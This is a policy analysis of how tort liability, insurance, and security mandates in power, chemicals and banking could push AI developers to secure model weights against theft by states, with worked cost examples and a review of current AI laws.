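The ordinary controls from the previous section cost $1 billion and cut the chance of a theft from 20% to 12%. If the thief would use the model quietly, a theft would cost outsiders $90 billion and the developer nothing. A developer that can pay $90 billion in damages would buy the controls under either strict liability or negligence. Under strict liability, the controls would cut its expected payments from $18 billion to $10.8 billion. Under negligence, they would cut those payments from $18 billion to zero, as long as the court counts the controls as reasonable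 care.

Strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to work out which protections were worth buying. Under negligence, a developer has no reason to exceed the standard the court sets, even if it knows of a better measure.

The ranking changes if the developer is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay the full damages. Shavell (1986) points out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability as a $30,000 one. If the developer in the example has only $10 billion, the controls reduce its expected payments under strict liability by just $800 million, so it doesn't buy them. Under negligence, they reduce its expected payments from $2 billion to zero, so it does.

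*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money, as security does. That doesn't happen here because, although paying for the controls would leave the developer with $9 billion to lose, its total expected cost under strict liability would be $2.08 billion, still slightly more than if it did nothing.

Negligence has limits too, as an example from Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* shows. A developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. A basic safety programme costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk, an advanced one costs $50 million and leaves 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and leaves 0.1%. Under strict liability the developer picks the basic programme, for a total expected cost of $60 million.

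If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer spends $50 million on it and owes no damages. But if the court would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer does better to keep the basic one and risk a lawsuit. Under negligence, it would need about $30 billion in assets before the comprehensive programme was worth buying, compared with $37.5 billion under strict liability. The choice of rule therefore matters most for small developers with dangerous models.

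### When one theft in four comes to light

A developer that expects three in four thefts to go undetected will count only a quarter of the harm. To make it count all of the harm, a court would have to award four times the actual loss whenever a theft came to light. For a theft that costs outsiders $90 billion, the award would be $360 billion.

The table applies this to the earlier Gordon–Loeb example, in which the developer would lose $10 billion itself.

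| Liability for outsiders' losses | Expected payment per theft | Developer spends | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $347 million | 4.5% |
| Damages equal the harm | $22.5 billion | $706 million | 2.5% |
| Four times the harm, but the developer can pay only $150 billion | $37.5 billion | $875 million | 2.1% |
| Four times the harm, paid in full | $90 billion | $1,314 million | 1.4% |

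Even imperfect liability, with ordinary damages collected in one case out of four, would double the developer's security spending and prevent nearly half of the thefts.

A company worth over a trillion dollars might manage to pay $360 billion by selling shares and borrowing, though that is nearly three times the cash and short-term investments Anthropic held in June 2026. If only one theft in twenty were discovered, the award would have to be $1.8 trillion, more than Anthropic was worth at the end of its first day of trading. One in twenty may be a better estimate than one in four when an intelligence service uses a stolen model quietly. A court also can't calculate the right multiple, because nobody knows how many thefts go undiscovered.

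Liability could also make thefts harder to discover. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of lawsuits discourages companies from investigating their own risks, since whatever they find becomes evidence against them. For example, a developer that searches its logs for signs of an old intrusion may find the evidence a plaintiff needs. A duty to report thefts would help only with thefts the developer had noticed.

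### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

Some harms are too large for any company to pay for after the event. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making companies pay for the risk earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that the same conduct risked.

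Suppose weak security creates a 2% chance each year of a minor theft that does $1 billion of harm, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that does $2 trillion. The disaster's expected cost is $2 billion a year, but the developer could pay at most $500 billion, so its own expected cost is only $500 million a year. A court would have to add $75 billion to the $1 billion in damages for each minor theft to make up the $1.5 billion annual difference, because such thefts happen on average only once in fifty years.

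American law doesn't allow this now. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and according to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of the proposal, there is no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 75 times. Quadrupling damages to allow for undetected thefts would pass that test, because the punitive part would be three times the compensation. Weil thinks legislation is a more realistic route than persuading judges.

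The summary also concedes that the scheme works badly if small incidents are rare, or if companies can prevent them without reducing the larger danger. Both problems apply to theft by states. A criminal who steals a model and uses it for fraud may provide the early case that the scheme needs, but an intelligence service tries to avoid providing one. A developer could also respond by blocking criminals, whose thefts are likely to end in court, while doing nothing about spies. The punitive award should therefore depend on whether the neglected measure would have stopped both criminals and spies. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would probably stop both, but better fraud monitoring would not.

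### Who could sue over stolen weights?

No court has decided a claim of this kind, so the closest precedents are cases about other dangerous things that people stole. Robert Stevens died in 2001 after inhaling anthrax sent to his workplace. His widow sued the federal government and the research institute Battelle, accusing them of storing or transporting anthrax carelessly. WFSU's *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens* (2008) records their defence that they weren't responsible for a stranger's crime and had no special relationship with Stevens.

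The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked Florida's highest court whether a laboratory that handles such materials owes the general public a duty of reasonable care to prevent someone from intercepting and spreading them. In October 2008 the Florida court said that it does, but didn't decide whether anyone had been careless. The government settled in 2011 for $2.5 million.

Ramakrishnan relies partly on this case to argue that a developer who stores weights carelessly can be liable if a thief uses them to kill people. Lawfare likewise takes the general duty not to harm people or their property to cover careless storage of a model. The argument is plausible, but courts in other states needn't follow Florida's, and judges sometimes make exceptions to the duty on policy grounds. They might also hesitate to equate a general-purpose model with anthrax.

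A developer sued over stolen model weights may not escape liability by blaming the thief. Under a rule that many American courts follow, a crime doesn't excuse a careless defendant if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. Failing to secure weights is careless because someone may steal them. A developer that has warned its investors about foreign spies will also find it hard to convince a jury that it couldn't have foreseen espionage.

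Causation is the harder part. If hackers use a stolen model to shut down a city's power, the victims have to show that the hackers used that model, even though it ran on private machines and the developer has no logs of its use. They also have to show that the attack wouldn't have happened without the theft, while the developer argues that the hackers could have downloaded an open model nearly as good. And they have to show that the developer's carelessness led to the theft. If the developer failed to require a second approval for copying weights, but the spies got in through tampered hardware, the missing approval didn't cause the theft.

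Weil considers this last requirement a serious obstacle and a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that American judges often relax the rules when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it. The inference would be weaker if the attacker were a state with many ways in, because it might have succeeded whatever the developer did. If so, the developer's objection is substantive, because extra spending wouldn't have prevented the loss.

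Even victims who can prove all this may be unable to recover their losses. Negligence law mainly covers injury and property damage, and it covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* acknowledges that strict liability for dangerous activities has a similar limit. A rival developer that loses customers to a cheap copy probably has no case. If a stolen model costs the United States part of its military lead, no private person owns what was lost, and officials may refuse to release the secret evidence that identifies the thief.

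If people can sue over only $30 billion of the $90 billion in losses, and one theft in four comes to light, the developer expects to pay $7.5 billion per theft. It would then spend about $492 million on security, $145 million more than it would without liability. The losses that liability doesn't cover are mostly the national-security losses that make theft by a state different from theft by a gang.

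### A premium for weak locks

Insurance can turn a distant risk into an annual bill. An insurer that sells a developer $5 billion of cover and sees a 4% chance of a claim each year will charge at least $200 million a year. If the developer halves the risk, it saves $100 million a year, even if no one ever attempts a theft. The insurer can also refuse to sell cover until the developer installs specified security controls.

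But a company that can't pay for the whole harm has less reason to insure against it. Shavell's defendant with $30,000 would have to buy $100,000 of cover, and 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A legal requirement to insure removes the option of going uninsured. Weil wants the required cover to increase with the model's dangerous capabilities, partly because a developer's managers may be too optimistic and would have to persuade an insurer before they could train or release the model.

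Compulsory insurance can also make security worse, because an insured company has less to lose from a theft and so less reason to prevent one (moral hazard). Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe it and weaken care if they can't. An insurer can easily check that a data center has a mantrap, but can't easily tell whether a foreign service has recruited someone with access to the building.

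Insurers also need data on past losses to set a price. Car insurers have records of millions of accidents, but no state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Only a few frontier developers would be paying premiums, so one claim could wipe out decades of them.

Correlated losses make this worse. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance of losing $10 million in a year. If their risks are independent, the insurer expects to pay about $100 million a year and will hardly ever pay more than $200 million. If a single flaw in shared software would hit all of them at once, the average is the same, but about once in a century the insurer owes $10 billion. A stolen model that hackers use against thousands of companies would produce correlated claims like these. Global cyber insurance premiums were roughly $16 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of the $90 billion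 loss in the earlier example.

### Has cyber insurance made firms more secure?

For years, insurance did little to correct the incentives. A 2019 study of more than 100 American cyber policies by Romanosky and three colleagues found that many insurers charged a flat rate or based the price mainly on a client's size and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for the client's security. In 2021 the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded that cyber insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

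By 2020, claims from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, were making cyber insurance unprofitable for many insurers. In response, insurers raised prices and began to require security measures such as a second proof of identity at login, turning away companies that lacked them. According to the broker Marsh, average American prices in the last quarter of 2021 were more than double those of a year earlier.

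Marsh's parent company later compared clients' security questionnaires with their claims. Companies that had tightened the default settings on their systems were less than a fifth as likely to suffer an incident as those that hadn't. The settings may not explain the whole difference, because companies that tighten them probably take other precautions too.

The ransomware episode suggests that insurers demand better security only when losses are frequent, the cause is visible and the remedy is cheap. None of these conditions holds when a state steals model weights. Insurance would probably push a careless developer towards the basic controls that RAND recommended in 2024, but would do little for protection above SL3.

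### Merck and the war exclusion

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from a Ukrainian accounting program to companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya damaged more than 40,000 computers at the American drug maker Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Several insurers refused to pay, citing a clause that excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

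Merck won in a New Jersey court in December 2021 and again on appeal in May 2023. The appeal judges held that the exclusion required military action to be involved in some way, and that it didn't cover an attack on a company that sold accounting software to ordinary businesses. The remaining insurers, with about $700 million at stake, settled in January 2024 before the state's supreme court could hear the case.

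In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told the insurers in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed after March 2023. At a minimum, a policy has to exclude attacks that significantly impair a state's ability to function or its security capabilities, and set out how the insurer and the client will decide whether a state was responsible.

If a spy quietly copies a model, the theft may fall outside the minimum exclusion that Lloyd's requires, because the country can still function. But an insurer could argue that losing a militarily important model impairs the country's security, and some policies exclude more than Lloyd's requires. Even if no exclusion applies, the developer may not be covered for the loss of the model, because cyber policies typically pay for investigations, lost business and claims over personal data, but not for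 the value of stolen trade secrets.

Such exclusions also affect premiums. If a policy covers theft by criminals but not by states, the developer gets a discount for measures that stop criminals but none for the extra measures needed only against states. This pricing is sensible for the insurer, but it has the same gap as the developer's own incentives.

### What AI insurance covers

A small market in AI insurance appeared in 2025. In April, the start-up Armilla began selling cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's, for losses when an AI product performs badly. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, followed in July with a safety standard for AI agents and insurance tied to it. An insurer that tests a chatbot before covering it is doing what insurers should do in theory. But both products mainly concern mistakes AI systems make in use, not the theft of a model.

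Larger insurers were meanwhile limiting their exposure. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI-related claims for several kinds of business liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. If a developer were sued because someone used its stolen model to injure people, its cyber policy might therefore exclude the injuries, and its general liability policy might exclude claims involving AI.

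In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the paper's sources put the amount much lower. Even $300 million would cover only a third of one percent of a $90 billion loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the paper that the industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that supply models. Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable catastrophes is consistent with that.

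### A cap, with the government behind it

The United States has faced uninsurable losses before. Private insurers wouldn't cover the worst possible accident at a nuclear plant, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price–Anderson Act. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress created a federal reinsurance programme the following year. (Reinsurance is insurance for insurers.)

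| | Nuclear power | Terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Operators of large reactors must buy $500 million of cover | Insurers must offer cover, which most customers may decline |
| Next layer | All operators contribute, up to about $166 million per reactor | Each insurer pays a deductible, then the Treasury pays 80% of the rest |
| Limit | About $16 billion per accident; Congress decides what happens beyond it | $100 billion a year |
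| Attack by a state | The scheme excludes claims arising from an act of war | The Treasury must certify an act of terrorism |

The nuclear scheme gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety, because all of them pay when one has a serious accident. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up an institute whose inspectors visit every plant. A similar pool of AI developers could help with the weakest-link problem, because developers with strong security would want to inspect those with weak security and could make inspection a condition of membership.

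But sharing a loss also weakens each member's incentive to protect its model. If five developers split outsiders' losses of $90 billion equally, the one whose model was stolen pays only $18 billion. In the Gordon–Loeb example, it would spend about $648 million on security, half of what it would spend if it bore the whole loss. The pool offsets this only if inspections work or it charges careless members more.

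A liability cap affects incentives in the same way as a lack of assets, because the developer ignores any harm above the cap. Nuclear operators have a cap, but they also accept strict federal safety rules. Without such rules, a cap on AI liability would subsidize risk-taking.

The US terrorism insurance programme fits the theft of model weights poorly. A certified act has to be violent or dangerous and part of an effort to coerce the public or influence the government, and a secret theft isn't an attempt to coerce anyone. The programme is also a weak precedent for improving security. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the federal guarantee, and the government recovers some of its costs from policyholders afterwards, so the guarantee gives careful building owners no discount. The government has never certified an act under the programme, so it is untested in a real disaster.

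### What lawmakers have proposed

*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) sorts proposals on harm from AI agents into ordinary liability, immunity in return for good governance, and funds that compensate victims regardless of fault. None of these suits theft of model weights well. A fund, for example, could pay victims who can't prove whose model the attackers used, but it would not improve security unless developers' contributions depended on their defences.

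Few liability proposals mention theft directly. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), a paper on pandemic risks, suggested that developers who release dangerous weights, or fail to secure them against outsiders and insiders, should pay for any damage above a set threshold. It would require insurance only from developers who release weights on purpose.

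California came closest to a law when its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required reasonable protection against theft by sophisticated attackers and let the state's attorney general sue over resulting harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, arguing among other things that it would slow innovation, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would let people sue AI developers under principles taken from product liability. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary product liability doesn't cover stolen weights because the developer never sold or distributed them. If so, the AI LEAD Act might not cover them either.

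Some proposals would reduce liability instead. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers who join an approved governance scheme from tort claims over misuse by users. A thief isn't ordinarily considered a user, but a law that left this unclear could protect a developer whose weights were stolen. Anthropic (2026) took the opposite position in its *Advanced AI Framework*, writing that compliance with federal rules should not by itself give a developer immunity or even a presumption against liability. That is unusual for a company that could be sued, though a developer that thinks its security is better than its rivals' has less to fear from lawsuits.

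*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to one critic of liability, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who fears that a patchwork of state laws would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. Compulsory insurance would be hardest on a small developer with a powerful model, which is also the company most likely to be unable to pay the damages it owes. A well-informed insurer should charge that developer little if its model is harmless, but insurers aren't yet well informed and might charge everyone as if the worst forecasts were true.

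Ramakrishnan favours liability but thinks it inadequate alone, and wants regulators or neutral experts to check developers' precautions before harm occurs. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be central rather than merely fill gaps until regulation arrives, because it addresses the externality directly. Weil may be right about accidents whose victims can identify the model, but too much of the harm from theft by a state is secret or legally unclaimable for liability to be the main remedy.

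A government could avoid having to detect thefts by charging developers for the risk of theft instead. Each year it would estimate the chance that a state could steal a developer's model, multiply this by the likely harm to outsiders, and bill the developer for the result. In the Gordon–Loeb example, the bill would fall from about $4 billion at the developer's own choice of security to $1.3 billion at the social optimum, which would more than cover the extra $967 million of protection. But inspectors would have to judge how well each developer could resist an intelligence service, and officials who could do that reliably could also simply require the protection.

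## What have security mandates achieved in power, chemicals and banking?

American law has long required some companies to protect themselves because a break-in could hurt people who have no say in how much the companies spend on security. Power companies, chemical plants and banks all face such rules, or did until recently.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry body, writes the rules for electricity, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran the chemical programme until 2023. Several federal and state agencies supervise banks.

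| | Electricity | Chemicals | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards | Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), 2007–2023 | Federal safeguards rules; New York's Part 500 |
| Harm to outsiders | One company's failure can black out its neighbours | Terrorists could release or steal dangerous chemicals | Thieves take customers' data, and trouble can spread between banks |
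| How duties scale | Three impact levels | Four risk tiers for high-risk sites | Size and complexity of the firm |
| Who checks | NERC, regional bodies and FERC | Federal inspectors, about every two years | Examiners, who work permanently at the largest banks |
| Penalties | Over $1 million per violation per day | Daily fines and orders to stop operating | Fines and orders to change how the bank runs |
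| Who pays for the security | Electricity customers, through regulated rates | The facility | The bank, its owners and its customers |

### Strict rules for a fifth of the power

In August 2003, a software fault and overgrown trees in Ohio led to a blackout that affected about 50 million people. Grid reliability rules were voluntary at the time, so a careless company could cause outages on neighbouring grids without breaking any law. Congress made the rules mandatory in 2005, and FERC approved the first eight cybersecurity standards for the grid, known as CIP, in 2008.

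The duties depend on how much damage an attacker could do through a computer system. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2019), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, low-impact systems had to meet only two of the 11 standards. These included systems controlling less than 1,500 megawatts at one power plant, roughly the output of one very large nuclear reactor. Larger systems had to meet all 11, and certain control centers faced stricter versions.

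At most about 20% of American generating capacity came from plants under the full standards. NERC encouraged companies to split their control systems so that each one stayed below the 1,500-megawatt threshold. A 3,000-megawatt plant could avoid the full standards by using three separate 1,000-megawatt systems. Splitting limits what an attacker can do with one break-in, but an attacker who found a flaw common to all three systems could still shut down the whole plant. GAO found that nobody had assessed the risk of a coordinated attack when setting the threshold.

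Dealing with this took more than six years. NERC proposed new controls for low-impact systems in December 2024, and FERC approved them in March 2026 in *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026). Companies will have to check the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that the standard doesn't do enough to make companies respond to what they detect. FERC replied that companies must already have response plans, and left the rest to future guidance.

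The best-known CIP fine came in 2019, when a company agreed to pay $10 million for 127 violations. NERC didn't name the company, but press reports identified it as Duke Energy, which earns that much revenue in about four hours. Withholding the name may deny attackers useful information, but it also prevents investors and customers from punishing the company.

A utility can usually recover the reasonable cost of security through its regulated rates. If a utility with two million customers spends $50 million on security, each customer pays $25, and most can't switch to another supplier. The utility also earns a return on the equipment it buys, so its regulator may have to worry about too much spending as well as too little.

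GAO compared the CIP standards with a widely used federal cybersecurity framework. Of the 12 categories in the framework's two parts on identifying risks and protecting systems, the standards fully covered one, substantially covered two, partly covered seven and did not address two. MeriTalk reported that NERC disagreed with GAO's findings. Because GAO compared only documents, its results can't show whether anyone followed the standards or whether following them kept attackers out of the grid.

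The record of incidents is also inconclusive. Power companies reported 17 suspected cyber events to the Department of Energy between 2014 and 2018. Only four turned out to be related to cybersecurity, and none caused an outage. That might mean the standards work, or that capable attackers were saving their access for a war.

There is also no reliable estimate of the risk to measure progress against. In draft studies of the western grid, the Department of Energy estimated in 2017 that a cyberattack would cause a large loss of power about once in 100 years. Its estimate rose to nearly once in 10 years in 2018, then returned to once in 100 years in 2019. GAO found no documented technical reason for these changes.

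NERC's own *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) says that most of the technology used to run the grid now falls outside the medium and high levels, because the grid has changed faster than the standards. It also finds persistent gaps in basic tasks, such as tracking equipment and installing security updates, 18 years after FERC approved the first standards.

### What happened when the chemical rules ended?

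The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), which began in 2007, covered about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026). The Department of Homeland Security selected them mainly by the type and quantity of chemicals they held. Each had to meet 18 performance standards, which set goals such as a secure perimeter or protected computers and let the owner choose how to achieve them. Federal inspectors checked whether each site followed its approved security plan.

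DHS's chemical security programme at first relied on facilities' own reports to decide which were dangerous. GAO estimated that about 2,700 of 6,400 facilities with a toxic-release risk had misreported the area they endangered. DHS later began verifying the reports and revised its method, as HSToday describes. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020) found that the programme hadn't updated its cybersecurity guidance in more than 10 years and didn't measure whether its inspectors' cybersecurity training worked.

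Congress let CFATS expire in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul argued that the rules were costly, duplicated other programmes and kept new companies out of the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) notes that GAO found some overlap between CFATS and six of the eight other federal programmes it examined, but also gaps where the law exempted certain facilities from CFATS.

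When the rules suddenly ended, researchers could have studied what they had achieved by inspecting a sample of formerly regulated facilities a year later and counting the alarms, guards and background checks that had been dropped. GAO reports no such study. By June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had run the programme within DHS, hadn't assessed the effect. GAO wanted to analyse the old inspection data but found it no longer reliable enough to use.

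Some evidence suggests that the inspections mattered. CISA officials told GAO that inspectors used to find alarm systems that nobody monitored, poor control of mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. The owners had promised in writing to prevent such problems, so requiring a plan wasn't enough. But finding and fixing these problems doesn't show how often terrorists would have exploited them.

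The programme also checked about 500,000 people with access to the facilities against the government's terrorist watchlist and found 13 matches. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the companies' own costs. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but no one has said whether any was. The checks may also have deterred people from applying.

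Companies can't run these checks themselves because the watchlist belongs to the government, and AI developers likewise depend on the government for government vetting. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary checks, but DHS rejected the recommendation in August 2026. CISA may also lack the people to run them, since its active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025.

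The programme created a security risk of its own, because a regulator that collects every company's weaknesses in one place is a very attractive target for foreign spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into the CISA system that held the facilities' security plans and vulnerability assessments, though CISA found no evidence that they had taken anything.

### Banks with examiners in the building

Bank supervision is the most intensive of the three. A 1999 law required regulators to make financial firms protect customers' information. The bank regulators' guidelines require a written security programme suited to the bank's size and activities, and the Federal Trade Commission has a similar rule for lenders and other financial firms that aren't banks. At the largest national banks, examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) work on site throughout the year, so they can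 question managers and see changes to systems between formal examinations.

Resident examiners don't guarantee good security. In 2019 a hacker took data on about 100 million Americans from Capital One, a large national bank. The OCC fined the bank $80 million, about one day's revenue, for failing to assess the risks properly before moving its systems to the cloud. The OCC has been hacked too, and disclosed in 2025 that intruders had read some of its officials' emails, which included sensitive information about banks.

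In 2017, New York's financial regulator adopted a rule called Part 500, which requires yearly penetration tests, notice of serious incidents within 72 hours and a security programme based on a risk assessment. Amendments in 2023 required the largest firms to have independent audits and made the top executive sign the annual compliance statement. The insurer GEICO agreed to pay $9.75 million in 2024 after hackers stole data on about 116,000 New Yorkers.

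Britain goes further by testing whether the defences work. In its CBEST programme, which began in 2014, hired testers attack the live systems of important financial firms, using methods that intelligence specialists consider realistic for each firm. The testers imitate attackers such as capable states, criminal groups and malicious insiders.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* summarizes 13 such tests, in which the testers succeeded with 469 tactics, or about 36 per test. A tactic is a single step in an attack, such as stealing a password or moving from one computer to another, not a separate breach. The testers exploited weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, missing updates and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* concludes that basic gaps persist even at the world's most regulated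 institutions.

The results show a lot about how those firms can fail, but not whether CBEST has made them safer, because the Bank didn't publish the share of tests in which the attackers reached their goal or a comparison with earlier years. The same firms had rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in every area. That doesn't contradict the test results, since threat intelligence is only one part of security, but a supervisor who saw only the self-ratings would not have known about the passwords kept in spreadsheets.

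Some of the best evidence that a security law reduced harm concerns a simpler rule, which requires companies to notify people of data breaches. American states adopted this rule at different times, so Romanosky and two colleagues could compare identity theft before and after each law. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%. The study worked because identity theft has enough victims to count and they usually notice it, neither of which is true of AI model theft.

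### A Chinese state group in a small town's utility

In February 2024, U.S. agencies warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into American energy, water, transport and communications organizations and had stayed hidden in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt their operations in a crisis.

One victim was the public electric utility for Littleton and Boxborough, two small towns in Massachusetts. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the hackers stole information about the systems that run its equipment. According to MITRE's *Dark Reading*, they got in through a firewall vulnerability that had been known for a year. CyberInsider's *Chinese State Hackers Maintained Year-Long Access to U.S. Electric Utility Network* reports that the utility learned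 of the break-in from the FBI in November 2023.

The full CIP standards almost certainly didn't apply to this utility, because it is far too small to reach the 1,500-megawatt threshold and U.S. states mostly regulate local distribution. The break-in is therefore evidence against the way the rules divide the grid rather than against the full standards. A foreign government that wants to learn how American utilities work, or to prepare many small disruptions, can start with the utilities that have the fewest security requirements.

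The case also suggests that an ordinary mandate can help against a state. Installing a year-old security fix is a basic measure, well below what RAND would require for SL4. The utility had also separated its office network from the network that runs its equipment, and MITRE credits that separation with keeping the hackers out of the equipment network. A determined intelligence service might have used a better tool if the firewall had been up to date, but that would have taken more resources and risked exposing the tool.

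Dragos sells the monitoring system the utility used and also published the best-known account (Dragos, 2025), so its praise for the system deserves some caution. No one disputes that the first warning came from the government. A rule requiring the utility to buy better monitoring might have revealed the hackers sooner, but it wouldn't have given the utility the FBI's knowledge of what they were doing elsewhere.

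### Would similar rules work for AI developers?

CIP applies to 1,673 organizations, whereas a rule for frontier developers might apply to five, which makes close supervision affordable. Placing thirty resident security examiners at each of the five would take 150 people, fewer than CISA had for chemicals in 2024. At $500,000 each, they would cost $75 million a year, which is little compared with what the developers earn. But with so few companies, regulators would find it hard to learn from statistics, and examiners may be lenient with a company they hope to work for later.

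AI systems change much faster than power plants. A developer may replace its best model several times while a regulator is still revising one standard, and guidance as old as the CFATS cybersecurity guidance would predate large language models. A rule that sets a goal, such as stopping a test team with a given budget from copying the model weights, would stay useful longer than a list of products and settings. Officials would still have to keep raising the budget, since AI has made attacks much cheaper.

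A utility can pass the cost of protection on to customers who have no other supplier, but an AI developer's customers can switch to a competitor, a foreign company or a free model. A rule for all American developers would keep them from losing customers to one another over this cost, but not to foreign companies. If a government wants more protection than a developer can fund through its prices, it may have to pay for part of it. Public funding is easiest to justify for measures needed only against state attackers.

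Finding qualified regulators may be the hardest part of a security mandate for AI developers. Without enough of them, the mandate would mostly produce documents rather than better security. An examiner has to understand both AI systems and foreign intelligence services, and developers pay such people far more than the government does. An agency can also quickly lose expertise that took a decade to build, as CISA did when it lost three quarters of its chemical security staff in a year.

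### What AI law already requires

AI developers already have some legal duties to protect their models. The table leaves out Illinois's SB 315, whose status and terms are less certain.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
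| Security duty | Adequate protection for the most capable general-purpose models | Publish and follow a plan that covers securing unreleased weights | Largely follows California's after amendments in 2026 |
| Attackers it names | Outsiders who aren't states, insiders, and others the developer expects | Any "internal or external parties" | No specific class |
| Requires protection against states? | No | No | No |
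| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European code is the most specific. It is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that signs must decide which attackers its security should stop, taking its models' abilities into account. A company that expects spies should include them among those attackers, but the code doesn't specify how strong a spy service it has to withstand. A March 2025 draft had set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version dropped that.

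The code also sensibly exempts a model from the security duties if anyone can already download a more capable one.

SB 53 requires a developer to follow the security plan it publishes, so a developer whose plan covered only criminals could comply without doing anything about nation-state attackers. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also small, since Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate.

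California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most of the thefts that matter here. A developer has to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and used it only for spying, the developer wouldn't have to tell the state. The European code covers serious breaches even if no one is injured, and it calls for a first report within five days when weights are stolen.

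New York's law gives oversight to the financial regulator that runs Part 500, so the regulator's new AI office will at least have colleagues who have inspected companies' cybersecurity. The law also gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents, the same deadline as in Part 500.

Anthropic proposed stronger federal duties in June 2026. Developers would have to report any theft of covered weights within 15 days, test their defences against outsiders and insiders, and tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found. The proposal lists "sophisticated state actors" as a threat but requires only security "scaled to the consequences of compromise", not the ability to stop those actors. Its basic list of penalties covers missing evaluations, safety plans and incident reports, but not weak security itself. OpenAI's proposed duty to secure whatever one controls also leaves open which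 attackers that security has to stop.

### Paperwork, delay and protection from newcomers

Critics of mandates often say that companies will try to satisfy auditors rather than stop attackers. There is some evidence for this in the power industry. FERC estimates that each small organization will pay about $19,000 to adopt the new controls for low-impact systems and another $14,938 for paperwork over three years, so paperwork makes up 44% of the cost. Auditors also rely on the companies' documents to check compliance.

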